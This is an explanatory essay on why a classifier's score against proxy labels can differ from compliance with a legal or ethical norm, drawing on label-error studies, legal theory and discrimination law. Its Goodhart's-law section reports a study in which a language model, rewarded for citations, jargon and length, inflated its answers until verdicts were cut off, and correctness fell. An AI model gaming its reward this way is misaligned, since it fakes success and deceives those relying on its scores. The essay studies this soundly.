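# When a good classifier satisfies a legal or ethical norm, and how to test it

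## What a classification proxy is and how it can differ from the norm

In October 2020 an automated classifier that detects nudity in photographs removed an Instagram post from Brazil that showed uncovered female nipples. The classifier had identified nudity correctly, but the post illustrated the signs of breast cancer, and the company's rules expressly allow nudity for that purpose. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, overturned the removal.

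Classification means assigning each item to one of a fixed set of categories. Much of the software used in content moderation, recruitment and medicine does this, and its developers usually report how often it picks the right category. A compliance reviewer instead asks whether the system does what the law or an ethical principle requires. A classifier can fail to meet that requirement even when it makes almost no mistakes.

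A *norm* is the legal or ethical requirement that a system has to satisfy, together with its exceptions, procedures and purpose. For the Instagram post, it is the whole rule on nudity, including the permission for health awareness. The *proxy task* is the sorting, flagging, labelling or scoring that developers build and test a system to do in place of applying the norm. Here it is finding nudity. The *reference label* is the answer a test counts as correct for an item. The *norm judgement* is the answer a competent decision-maker reaches by applying the norm itself. For this post, the reference label would be "nudity" and the norm judgement would be "allowed".

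A system that flags items can also be measured by its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are true cases, and its *recall*, the share of true cases that it flags. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) tested a program that finds duplicate pages in a large collection of scanned documents. They ran it on 1,472 pairs of pages that they had judged by hand, of which 403 were real matches. Every pair the program flagged was a real match, so precision was 100%. Recall was 82.9%, so it missed about 69 of the 403 matches. Both figures depend on whether the tester uses the reference label or the norm to decide what counts as a true case.

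In content moderation, the norm is a platform's rule or a country's speech law, and the proxy is detecting a kind of content, such as nudity or a slur. In hiring, the norm is the law against discrimination. Developers often use agreement with past hiring decisions as the proxy, while auditors often compare selection rates, for example with the four-fifths rule. This rule treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In medical triage, the norm is that patients receive care as quickly as their condition requires, and a common proxy is matching the urgency category a clinician gave a written case.

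Medical researchers know the problem from diagnostic tests. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) explains that studies of a new test usually cannot observe a patient's true health status, so they compare the new test with an imperfect reference test. In machine learning theory, a test with possibly faulty labels likewise measures only a "disagreement rate", while a test with trustworthy labels measures a system's risk, meaning its chance of being wrong (Diochnos, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, 2026). Diochnos is writing about corrupted labels, but the arithmetic is the same when a label accurately records nudity and still differs from the norm judgement.

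### How far the label score constrains the error that matters

For a system that makes yes/no decisions, let f be its output, Y the reference label and N the norm judgement. A published error rate is P(f≠Y), the probability that the output differs from the label. The reviewer wants P(f≠N), the probability that the output differs from the norm judgement. P(Y≠N), the probability that the label differs from the norm judgement, connects the two.

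With only two possible answers, f differs from N when exactly one of two things happens: the system departs from the label, or the label departs from the norm. If both happen, the two reversals cancel and the system is right by the norm after all. So

P(f≠N) = P(f≠Y) + P(Y≠N) − 2 × P(both happen).

The overlap in the last term can be as small as zero, and it can be no larger than the smaller of the two rates. Putting in these extremes gives the bounds

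|P(Y≠N) − P(f≠Y)| ≤ P(f≠N) ≤ P(f≠Y) + P(Y≠N).

The upper bound is an instance of the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. *Noise in Classification* (2020) uses the same inequality to relate a classifier's error to its disagreement with the best available classifier, and notes that this step holds for any pattern of label errors.

Suppose a moderation system has 3% error against its labels, and the labels disagree with the norm in 12% of cases. Out of 1,000 posts, the system disagrees with the label on 30, and the label disagrees with the norm on 120. If none of the 30 are among the 120, the system is wrong by the norm on 150 posts. If all 30 are, the system corrects 30 wrong labels and is wrong on 90. Its error against the norm is therefore between 9% and 15%, and the 3% figure can't narrow that range. If the two kinds of disagreement were statistically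 independent, the error would be about 14.3%, but there is seldom reason to expect that.

Suppose the developers now change the system until it matches every label. P(f≠Y) is then zero, so the bounds meet and the error against the norm is exactly 12%. This is an improvement if the earlier version's error was 15%, but the system has become worse if that error was 9%, meaning the earlier version was right and the label wrong in all 30 cases where they disagreed. A system that applied the norm without fault would score 88% on this test and rank below the one that scored 97%.

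An overall error rate can also understate the gap between the label and the norm for the people affected. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 posts contain nudity and that the rules allow 300 of those. A detector that flags exactly the 1,000 posts with nudity has 100% precision and recall against the nudity label. Against the norm, its recall is still 100% but its precision is 70%, so three in ten removals are wrongful. Yet the label and the norm disagree on only 3% of all posts, because they agree on the 9,000 without nudity.

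All of this requires a value for P(Y≠N), the rate at which the labels depart from the norm, which can't be computed from the labels alone. Someone has to apply the norm to a sample of cases, and competent reviewers will sometimes disagree. If they can only narrow the rate to between 8% and 12%, the system with 3% label error has a norm error between 5% and 15%.

### Why a better model does not close the gap by itself

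Larson and Leach provide real figures for the lower bound from RVL-CDIP, a standard document classification test with 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven annotators inspected every page over about two years and found roughly 10.5% of the labels wrong. Excluding pages whose assigned label is one of several valid ones reduces this to about 9.0%. The best published model has an error rate of 1.2% against the dataset's labels. The lower bound holds for 16 categories as it does for two, so if the test pages resemble the whole collection, the model gives a wrong label that is marked correct on at least 7.8% of pages. More than half of the wrong labels are on pages that fit none of the categories, so any category the model chose for those pages would be wrong.

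The original release came without category definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write their own. Another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially the one between letters and memos. "Wrong" here therefore means wrong by stated criteria. The same is true whenever someone compares labels with a norm, which is a reason to publish the criteria with the result.

A good model can reproduce bad labels when the errors follow a pattern it can learn. Random errors would not have this effect. If chance alone reversed 12% of the labels, regardless of what the posts contained, a system that was always right by the norm would still disagree with about 12% of them, and no system could be expected to do better. Diochnos shows that random noise of this kind preserves the expected ranking of systems, so the one that agrees best with the labels is also the closest to the truth. A measured error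 of 3% beside a 12% gap therefore suggests that the gap has a pattern and that the system has learned it. An omitted exception creates such a pattern because it pushes the label for every health-awareness post in the same direction.

The errors in RVL-CDIP are systematic too. Of the documents wrongly labelled as letters for which the reviewers found a correct category, 83.9% were memos. Models trained on such labels learn the mistaken convention and apply it with confidence, which makes them poor at finding the errors. An automated method that compares a model's predictions with the labels caught between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels in the test set.

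Label errors matter more when they are common relative to the classifier's own errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Label errors at that rate are a minor concern for a weak classifier. *TamilEOT* (2026) covers software that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. It estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate, based on one listener's judgement of 197 clips. The best model scored 86.13%, so its error against the truth is between 11% and 17%, most of which a better model could remove. Only a score well above 97.1% would mean that a model was agreeing with the labellers' mistakes.

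More data of the same kind does not help with a systematic gap either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes three defects in a record: it may be inaccurate, it may accurately record something other than the intended quality, or it may cover only a selected part of the population. Arrest records, for instance, reflect policing as well as offending, and employers observe job performance mainly for the people they hired. Improving a classifier's agreement with the available labels does not correct the last two defects. If two explanations of the records fit every record equally well, more records of that type cannot show which is right, and an institution needs outside evidence or an assumption it is prepared to defend.

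### Where the gap can open

The difference between a good score and a satisfied norm can enter at six places:

- The label: the reference answer follows an annotator's habit or a rule of construction that departs from the norm.
- The prediction target: the model predicts a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as health care cost does for health need.
- Omitted elements and exceptions: the task leaves out a condition that must hold before the rule applies, or a case that the rule exempts.
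- The threshold: the score at which the system acts sets a balance between false alarms and missed cases that the norm may not accept.
- The action taken: a correct classification leads to a response that the norm does not permit.
- Optimisation against the metric: training or selection for a high score produces systems that earn it in unintended ways.

Newer datasets have label problems too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes recent language model tests in which an answer counts as correct because it follows the rule used to build the test item, such as a format requirement, even though the rejected answer serves the request better.

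A reviewer should find out why a model predicts a substitute instead of the intended target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that someone could measure with enough money and effort but has not, such as detailed health needs. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) describes how Britain's welfare department wanted to find fraudulent claims but used as its target whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. That target groups honest errors with fraud, which requires intent. Coston treats this as a failure of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test or model captures the quality it is meant to capture, and warns that scoring a system against its own proxy can lead to approval of one that is "invalid with respect to the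 intended target".

Omitted elements are harder to see in a score, because one answer often combines several decisions. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined a test built on 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model has to call an action acceptable, unacceptable or neither, where "neither" is meant for stories to which the supplied norm does not apply. Singh and colleagues asked seven models first whether the norm applied and then whether the action conformed to it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.629 on applicability and 0.876 on conformity when the prompt contained the specific rule. When the prompt gave only a country's name, conformity fell to 0.534 and applicability to 0.045. Average accuracy on the original test was still 54.6% under that condition, although the models recognised fewer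 than 5% of the stories where the norm did not apply. Much of the poor performance is due to the task, which withheld the rule the models needed to answer correctly.

Setting a threshold means choosing which errors to tolerate. Larson and Leach set theirs so that every duplicate they reported would be genuine, and they accepted that they would miss some matches. That suits a study meant to produce a safe minimum count, but the same setting in triage would leave one in six urgent patients unflagged.

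Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer whose software forecasts how long applicants would stay in a job. The employer takes a forecast of a short stay as a sign that the applicant lacks diligence, and rejects them. Even if the forecasts are accurate, they do not show that the software measures diligence, and they do not justify the rejection. The inference about diligence and the decision to reject each need their own evidence.

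Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for a high score on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with this general form and traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Similarly, a classifier's proxy score may track the norm well until developers start to train for it. The law describes a tendency, and training on a proxy often works tolerably. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, accept that models may behave roughly as intended in many situations, but argue that developers cannot tell in advance at what point further optimisation will begin to do harm.

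Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained a language model on yes/no legal questions and rewarded it only for the number of citations, the density of legal jargon and the length of its answers. The reward rose steadily, but the share of correct answers on 320 fresh questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. This was mostly because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. The responses had grown until they reached the length limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. When the model did answer in the required form, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training, though the later figure covers only about 35 questions. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself.

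## Stating what the norm requires before choosing a metric

Reviewers who check labels against a norm need the norm written in enough detail that they could find a system in breach of it. "The tool will treat applicants fairly" is not detailed enough, because the tool's developers could argue that almost any result is consistent with it.

Take a park that bans vehicles and enforces the ban with a camera. Software recognises vehicles in the pictures and sends each owner a fine. Before anyone measures how well the software recognises vehicles, the park authority should answer six questions:

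1. Who owes the duty, and to whom? Drivers have a duty to keep out. The authority has a separate duty to fine only those who broke the rule, and this is the duty that the camera system can breach.
2. What are the elements, meaning the conditions that must hold before the rule applies? There has to be a vehicle, it has to be inside the park, and someone has to have driven it there.
3. What are the exceptions? An ambulance on a call is one, and the gardeners' truck may be another.
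4. What does the decision-maker have to weigh? If the fine is automatic, nothing. If the authority may waive it for a good reason, someone has to set that reason against the harm.
5. What procedure does the authority owe? The owner should receive notice of the fine, a reason that he or she can check, such as the photograph, and an appeal to a person with the power to cancel it.
6. What outcome does the norm seek? Here it is safe and quiet paths. If accidents continue after the cars have gone, the authority should look at the rule again.

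Each answer should produce a sentence describing a breach, such as "the system breaches the norm if it fines an ambulance on a call". A system whose detector has perfect precision and recall for vehicles would still do this every time an ambulance on a call drove in. These sentences also show which evidence is missing. Detection accuracy is evidence about the elements, but not about whether owners have an appeal that works.

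### Rules, standards and principles

Norms differ in how much they leave open until the moment of decision. A *rule* attaches a fixed consequence to stated facts, as a speed limit does. A *standard*, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, has to be evaluated in each case. A *principle* is a consideration that favours one side, which a decision-maker has to balance against others. For example, under the principle of data minimisation, organisations should process no more personal data than they need for their purpose. A test of a rule can compare the system's output with the facts. A test of a standard requires the judgement of people competent to apply it, and a test of a principle also requires a record of the competing considerations.

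Even a rule can be unclear about which cases it covers. In a 1958 article, quoted in Harvard's *legal theory* materials, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that general words have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases", and he called this feature of legal language its *open texture*.

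Law needs general words, so it can't avoid the problem. As Hart explained in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, a large society cannot direct each person individually, so its laws refer to classes of people, acts and things. These laws work only because most people can recognise a particular act as belonging to a class. Applying almost any law therefore involves classification, and a reviewer has no reason to object to classification itself.

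In the penumbra, though, careful people can reach opposite answers. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, works through the case of a woman who rides a scooter into the park. A court could decide that a scooter resembles a vehicle in the respects that matter for the ban and uphold her fine, or decide that it doesn't and that the ban does not cover her. Its reasoning would have the same structure either way. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes a real dispute in which a US appeals judge consulted an AI model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

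The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that applying a rule could go wrong even in core cases. Schauer (2008) recounts his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but excluding it would do little to serve a ban meant to keep paths safe and quiet. According to notes from Pomona College, Hart replied to such critics that some unclear applications do not make the law unclear in general. Most laws are easy to follow because most of their applications are obvious.

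A test set can reflect both views. The reviewer gives each case in the core a single reference label. For cases in the penumbra, the reviewer records either the disagreement or the reading the responsible lawyer has adopted, and reports the score on them separately. Fuller's truck also belongs in the set, as a case where "vehicle" is the right label but a fine would be wrong.

### Conforming to a norm and complying with it

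The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished *conforming* to a reason for action, which means doing what it supports, from *complying* with it, which means doing so because of that reason. A driver whose old car can't reach the speed limit conforms to the limit without complying with it.

A speed limit requires only conformity. Speeding is a strict liability offence, and Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains that such offences require only a voluntary act, whatever the person's reasons. Conformity is also enough for filing deadlines, tax arithmetic and a shop's food storage temperatures. A system that reliably produces the right result satisfies norms like these, whatever method it uses.

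Parts of discrimination law require more than a comparison of results. In the United States, *disparate treatment* is the intentional use of a protected characteristic such as race, and a claimant has to show that the characteristic caused the decision. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) compares two imaginary lending programs to show why results alone can't establish this. One lends in a group of zip codes that is unrelated to race. The other favours predominantly white zip codes, then hides the pattern by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn one down. Race has no statistical association with the outcome in either program, so comparing approval rates cannot distinguish them. A reviewer who can read the code will find a step in the second program that predicts race and influences the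 decision.

Software does not act for reasons in Raz's sense, so a reviewer can instead examine the causal route from the input to the decision. Conformity is also not enough when an authority has to explain its decision. For example, a refusal of benefits can be correct and still unlawful if the agency can't state its grounds.

### From a legal requirement to a trained model

A written norm still has to become something that developers can build and measure. Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025), in *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem*, call this step *operationalisation*. One obligation often permits several operationalisations, and each can affect the model's accuracy and its performance on other obligations in ways that nobody can predict before training. Their framework has five stages:

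1. Lawyers identify the obligations that apply and commit themselves to the reading they believe the authorities would accept.
2. Lawyers and data scientists translate each requirement into one or more technical measures where needed, and choose a metric or a rule of thumb to evaluate it.
3. Data scientists combine these measures into workable sets and train models on each set.
4. The team compares the models on predictive performance and on every legal metric, to see what each gain costs elsewhere.
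5. The team selects a model and writes the legal justification for it.

Hanson and colleagues illustrate the framework with a bank whose classifier flags possible money laundering for further investigation. The legal team identifies five requirements: limit the personal data used, avoid discrimination by gender, prevent the model itself from counting as personal data, keep the model explainable, and catch enough laundering to satisfy supervisors.

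The team then lists two options for each of three decisions, which gives eight possible combinations. To avoid discrimination, it can delete the gender column, or delete it and also adjust some of the model's decisions to make results for men and women more alike. To protect privacy, it can reduce the number of training records, or do that and also blur personal details until each record is indistinguishable from at least six others. For the model, it can use a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, or a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

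The results in the example are invented, but they show the kind of choice a team would face. Set 3 and Set 7 differ only in the adjustment for gender:

| | Set 3 (no adjustment) | Set 7 (adjustment) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gender disparity among comparable clients | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Out of 1,000 laundering transactions, Set 3 would miss 70 and Set 7 would miss 110. Choosing Set 7 would therefore reduce the disparity from 0.11 to 0.03 but miss 40 more cases. The team chooses Set 3 because it expects some disparity, thinks unmeasured circumstances probably explain part of it, and believes close monitoring can deal with the remaining risk.

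That justification would be stronger if the team had said beforehand how much disparity it would accept. The case sets no limit, so no figure could have counted as a failure, and five of the other seven models had less disparity than the one chosen. If the team had written "above 0.05 we need evidence of a legitimate cause", it would have had to produce the evidence or pick another model. The file is also inconsistent about which model the bank is deploying, since Set 3 is a random forest in the justification but a logistic regression in the list of sets.

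The example also assumes that the labels are correct. In a real bank, many labels would come from earlier investigations, which leave out any laundering that nobody noticed, so the recall that matters to the supervisor could be well below 0.93.

Hanson and colleagues caution that a good score on a metric makes it plausible that a model is lawful but cannot prove it. An average for a group can hide discrimination against one person, and a new court ruling can make a metric obsolete.

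### When a proxy is enough

A reviewer can accept a good proxy score as sufficient evidence about a norm when five conditions hold:

- The proxy reflects every element and exception that arises in practice, so that the reference label and the norm judgement seldom differ, even for small groups of people.
- Competent people who apply the norm reach the same answer, or the system hands over the cases on which they would not.
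- The norm is concerned only with the result, or the institution supplies the required notice, reasons and appeal by other means.
- The norm permits the action that follows from the classification.
- The proxy continues to match the norm after people learn how the system works, and someone checks it again when the law or the circumstances change.

A speed limit comes close to meeting all five. The main elements are a measured speed, a place and a number on a sign, and the driver's motives don't matter. Even so, it can leave open how to count offences. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes a study in which US researchers asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of a speed limit, using speed readings from a car on an hour-long commute. The programmers had to decide whether to count each reading above the limit as a separate offence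 or a run of consecutive readings as one. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who spends ten minutes above the limit has committed either 600 offences or one, and even perfectly accurate readings can't settle which. The question seldom arose for police officers with speed guns because they could not track a car continuously.

A speed limit doesn't fully specify the prohibited action, so legislators need to define what counts as one offence and say how the limit applies to emergency vehicles. Accurate speed measurements are then enough to decide who broke the limit. Goodhart's law is only a minor problem here, because drivers have to slow down to get a lower reading unless they can tamper with the sensor.

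Tax calculation is similar. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for encoding the French tax code clause by clause, so that a lawyer can compare each part of the program with the text behind it. Other statutes may be less clear than they look. Escher's *Cod(e)ifying The Law* reports preliminary experimental results showing that legal experts and programmers varied considerably in how they encoded the same kind of statutory advice tool. An institution can cheaply check whether a provision is unclear by having two teams encode it separately and examining the cases on which their programs disagree.

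Proportionality is much harder. A proportionate measure serves a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary, and imposes no burden that outweighs its benefit. In the money-laundering example, the legal team considers European case law that reserves intrusive monitoring for the most serious crimes. Critics argue that banks' monitoring systems violate this principle because they cover everything from terrorism to tax fraud. The team decides it needs no technical measure because its model looks only for money laundering and monitors every client equally closely. These facts about the model do not show that monitoring every client is justified.

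A classifier trained on past rulings to label measures as proportionate or not might predict rulings well and still be a poor basis for making them. A proportionate measure must be necessary, which depends on whether a less intrusive alternative exists, and the description of the measure may not mention one. A new technique could also make a measure unnecessary even though it was necessary when a court ruled on it. Judges must then weigh the measure's benefits against its intrusion on rights. Competent judges disagree about that balance, and they owe the parties reasons for their decision.

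Metrics can still inform parts of the assessment. At a precision of 0.79, 21 of every 100 flagged transactions are innocent, which gives some idea of the burden on clients, but someone has to decide whether the laundering the classifier uncovers justifies that burden.

### The argument that norms need judgement

Some legal scholars hold that a classifier can't apply a norm at all, however well it scores. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, supplies the main steps of the argument:

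1. Legal norms contain terms such as "reasonableness" and "good faith", and their wording does not settle how they apply to new circumstances.
2. Whoever applies such a term has to interpret it and give reasons for the chosen reading, which others can contest before an independent court.
3. Software needs unambiguous terms before it runs, so its designers fix one reading in advance through their choice of features, labels and thresholds.
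4. A reading fixed in advance can't adapt to circumstances that the designers did not foresee.
5. Software of this kind therefore repeats an earlier interpretation of the norm and does not apply the norm to the case.

Hildebrandt is mainly concerned with legal rules written as computer code. The argument also applies to classifiers whose output triggers a consequence at a preset threshold, as when a welfare agency stops payments to anyone its software flags as a probable fraudster. Hildebrandt also sees power shifting to the people who design the features and label the data, because they end up deciding what the law means.

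Hildebrandt's later article, *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022), uses an everyday example to show where interpretation enters. To count how many people like long hair, someone first has to decide which behaviour counts as liking it and which hair counts as long. In machine learning, paid labellers make many such decisions, which are not visible in the finished dataset. In slides for a talk the same year, *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architecture*, Hildebrandt adds that developers can make a concept computable "in different ways – and that difference matters".

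Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reach a similar conclusion from European discrimination law. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and which evidence to admit. Legislators deliberately left these choices open, but an automated test needs fixed thresholds. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, add that both computer scientists and lawyers often leave their normative assumptions unstated.

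The premise easiest to challenge is that software needs unambiguous terms before it runs. This is true of a decision tree but much less so of a language model, which can read a rule in ordinary language together with facts that nobody foresaw. *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2017), also by Hildebrandt, already distinguished machine learning, which draws on a kind of experience, from older legal software built on logic alone.

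*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that language models can reproduce expert legal judgements. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Three of six legally trained experts then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with a particular article of the EU's AI Act. Ten language models did the same task. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), reached an agreement of 0.863 with the median human rating, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was within one point of that rating on 113 excerpts. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.651 on a related but different scale. Excluding two of them, one strict and one lenient, raised that figure to 0.786.

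Agreement with a median can hide disagreement among experts. Three experts rated one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. A model that answers 5 matches the median exactly, but the expert who gave the 1 thought a breach very likely, and that expert's reasons might persuade a court in a real dispute.

The experiment therefore weakens the claim that software can't reach the same answers as contextual judgement. It doesn't affect the claim about procedure, because matching experts' ratings doesn't give a model the authority to decide or give the person affected a hearing. Hildebrandt's own position allows automated decisions as long as people can contest them in court.

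Wachter and colleagues also see a role for measurement. They warn that flexibility can become "runaway subjectivity", which would let developers choose whichever fairness metric suits them. They propose a standard statistic that every court can receive as evidence, leaving interpretation to judges. Datta and colleagues divide the work similarly. Their software searches a program for stand-ins for a protected characteristic, and a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a human expert, decides whether each use is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity. The argument from judgement is a good reason to leave the final decision to an accountable person, but a weak reason to deny that person a classifier's help.

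### The argument that people use proxies too

Other scholars reply that critics compare algorithms with an ideal that no human institution meets. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and several co-authors developed this line of thought in work on bail decisions, and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese did so for government agencies. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human decision-makers also rely on proxies for what a norm requires.
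2. They make mistakes, disagree with one another and respond to facts that should not matter.
3. When no available option applies a norm perfectly, an institution should choose the one that departs from it least.
4. The fair test of a classifier is therefore a comparison with the people who would otherwise decide.

People's use of proxies is easy to document. Datta and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US case about a company that required a high-school diploma for certain positions. The diploma was supposed to indicate competence but had little to do with it, and the requirement discriminated against Black employees.

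In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Legally irrelevant factors swayed the judges more easily than the model, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

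Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes passages from Posner and Saran's study in which they conclude that the human judges were better than GPT-4o. They regard the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad moral or social result. They also observe that GPT-4o decided much as law students did, and infer that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges too. That inference assumes that the professionals are better judges, which is part of what the experiment might have tested.

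Counting human errors requires a written norm, just as counting the classifier's errors does. If the norm requires judges to ignore a defendant's character, letting sympathy affect a decision is a mistake. If it allows for mercy, the norm may require that effect, and the classifier makes the mistake by leaving sympathy out. An institution that measures both the judges and the classifier against past human decisions assumes that those decisions were right.

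A fair comparison also has to include what happens after an error. Wachter and colleagues point out that people often notice when another person discriminates against them, but may never find out that an algorithm has disadvantaged them, and so can't begin a claim. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 of 1,000 valid benefit claims, and appeals correct 50 of those refusals. Software wrongly refuses only 80, but its letters are so uninformative that appeals correct just 10. The software makes fewer errors at the first decision but leaves 70 people without the money they are owed, compared with 50 under the officials.

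## Checking whether labels record facts or violations

A school that bans lunches with a lot of fried food might want software to check photographs of its trays. To train the software, developers could ask people whether each pictured meal contains a significant amount of fried food. The answer is a *descriptive label*, because it records only whether a fact is present. Developers could instead show people the rule and ask whether the meal violates it, which produces a *normative label*. The rule depends only on the food, so both questions should get the same answer.

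Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people reported fewer violations when they judged whether a rule was broken than when they judged the facts on which the rule depends. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train systems for judging violations on descriptive labels, which are cheap and often already exist, but few developers disclose enough to confirm this.

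### Four codes and two ways of asking

The researchers wrote four short codes, using real policies as models. An item violates a code if it has any one of three features:

- Clothing (an office or school dress code): high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt.
- Meal (a school lunch policy): high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
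- Pet (an apartment building's rule for dogs): large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance.
- Comment (an online forum's guidelines): negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language.

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. The labellers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the descriptive condition, labellers did not see the code. They answered yes or no for each of the three features, and the researchers counted a single yes as a violation. In the normative condition, labellers read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Nobody worked in more than one condition for the same code.

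The share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points per item for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. These averages ignore direction, so they include some chance variation. On an item that splits opinion evenly, two groups of 20 people from the same population would differ by about 13 points on average. The signed difference is a better guide to the effect, and it shows that the descriptive condition produced more violations for all four codes, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets.

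Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The share of items whose labels differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Chance alone can produce a significant result for up to 5% of items in such a test, so the figure for comments doesn't show that any particular comment was judged differently. Among contentious items, on which at least 20% of the descriptive labellers dissented, the highest share rose to 63%, again for meals.

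The most surprising result of the experiment is that people who had read the lunch policy were less likely to say that fried food was there. One might expect them to notice the food and then excuse it. The same happened for 11 of the 12 features across the four codes. Because the difference appears in the answers to single questions, it can't be explained by mistakes adding up over several questions. Three separate questions give a labeller three chances to say yes by mistake, and a 5% rate of mistakes on each would turn about 14% of innocent items into violations.

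### The effect on trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels for new items. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate for all four codes and wrongly reported more violations, although the difference in accuracy for comments was not significant in every test. These models were bound to lose some accuracy because the test treats the normative label as correct. But they lost as much as when the researchers corrupted 20–40% of the training labels at random, or discarded 50–95% of the training and validation data.

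For classifying comments, changing the labels improved accuracy more than using a larger language model, which is how developers often try to improve a classifier. Training the small model on normative instead of descriptive labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while training a larger model on descriptive labels improved it by 2.1%.

### Possible explanations

Labellers who read a dress code know that the clothes are for an office or a school, and may judge "high skin exposure" differently for that reason. To test this, the researchers added a third condition, descriptive-with-context, in which labellers learned the purpose of the features, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", but did not see the rule. Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones for every code. For meals and pets, the context made no significant difference to the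 descriptive labels. For comments, it increased the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

Two further checks used smaller samples of the items. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, made no significant difference. Neither did changing whether the verdict was asked for before or after the features. But in an older study of jurors, Simon and Mahan found that people were less likely to convict if they first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act.

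Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh the two possible mistakes differently when they judge whether a rule has been broken. Wrongly finding a violation may harm a dog's owner, while wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. Labellers may therefore avoid finding violations in close cases. This explanation fits the results, but Balagopalan acknowledges in Zewe's MIT News article, *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, that the team did not test why the gap arises.

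The layout of the task may also contribute, since the two conditions used different screens. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under five layouts, which differed only in how the questions were grouped and ordered. The definitions were identical. The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8%, when both questions appeared on one screen, to 33.5%, when people labelled a whole batch for hate speech first. This 6.7-point difference is similar to the gaps for clothing and comments. The gaps for meals and pets are more than twice as large, so layout alone is unlikely to explain them.

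The choice of people and materials also limits the findings. The labellers were online workers without legal training, and the team doesn't yet know whether doctors or lawyers show the same gap. The rules were invented, had no exceptions and affected nobody. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so their percentages don't estimate how many labels would change in an ordinary dataset. The codes don't specify how heavy a dog must be to count as large or how much sugar is too much. Without an agreed right answer, the experiment can show that the labels differ but not which ones are wrong.

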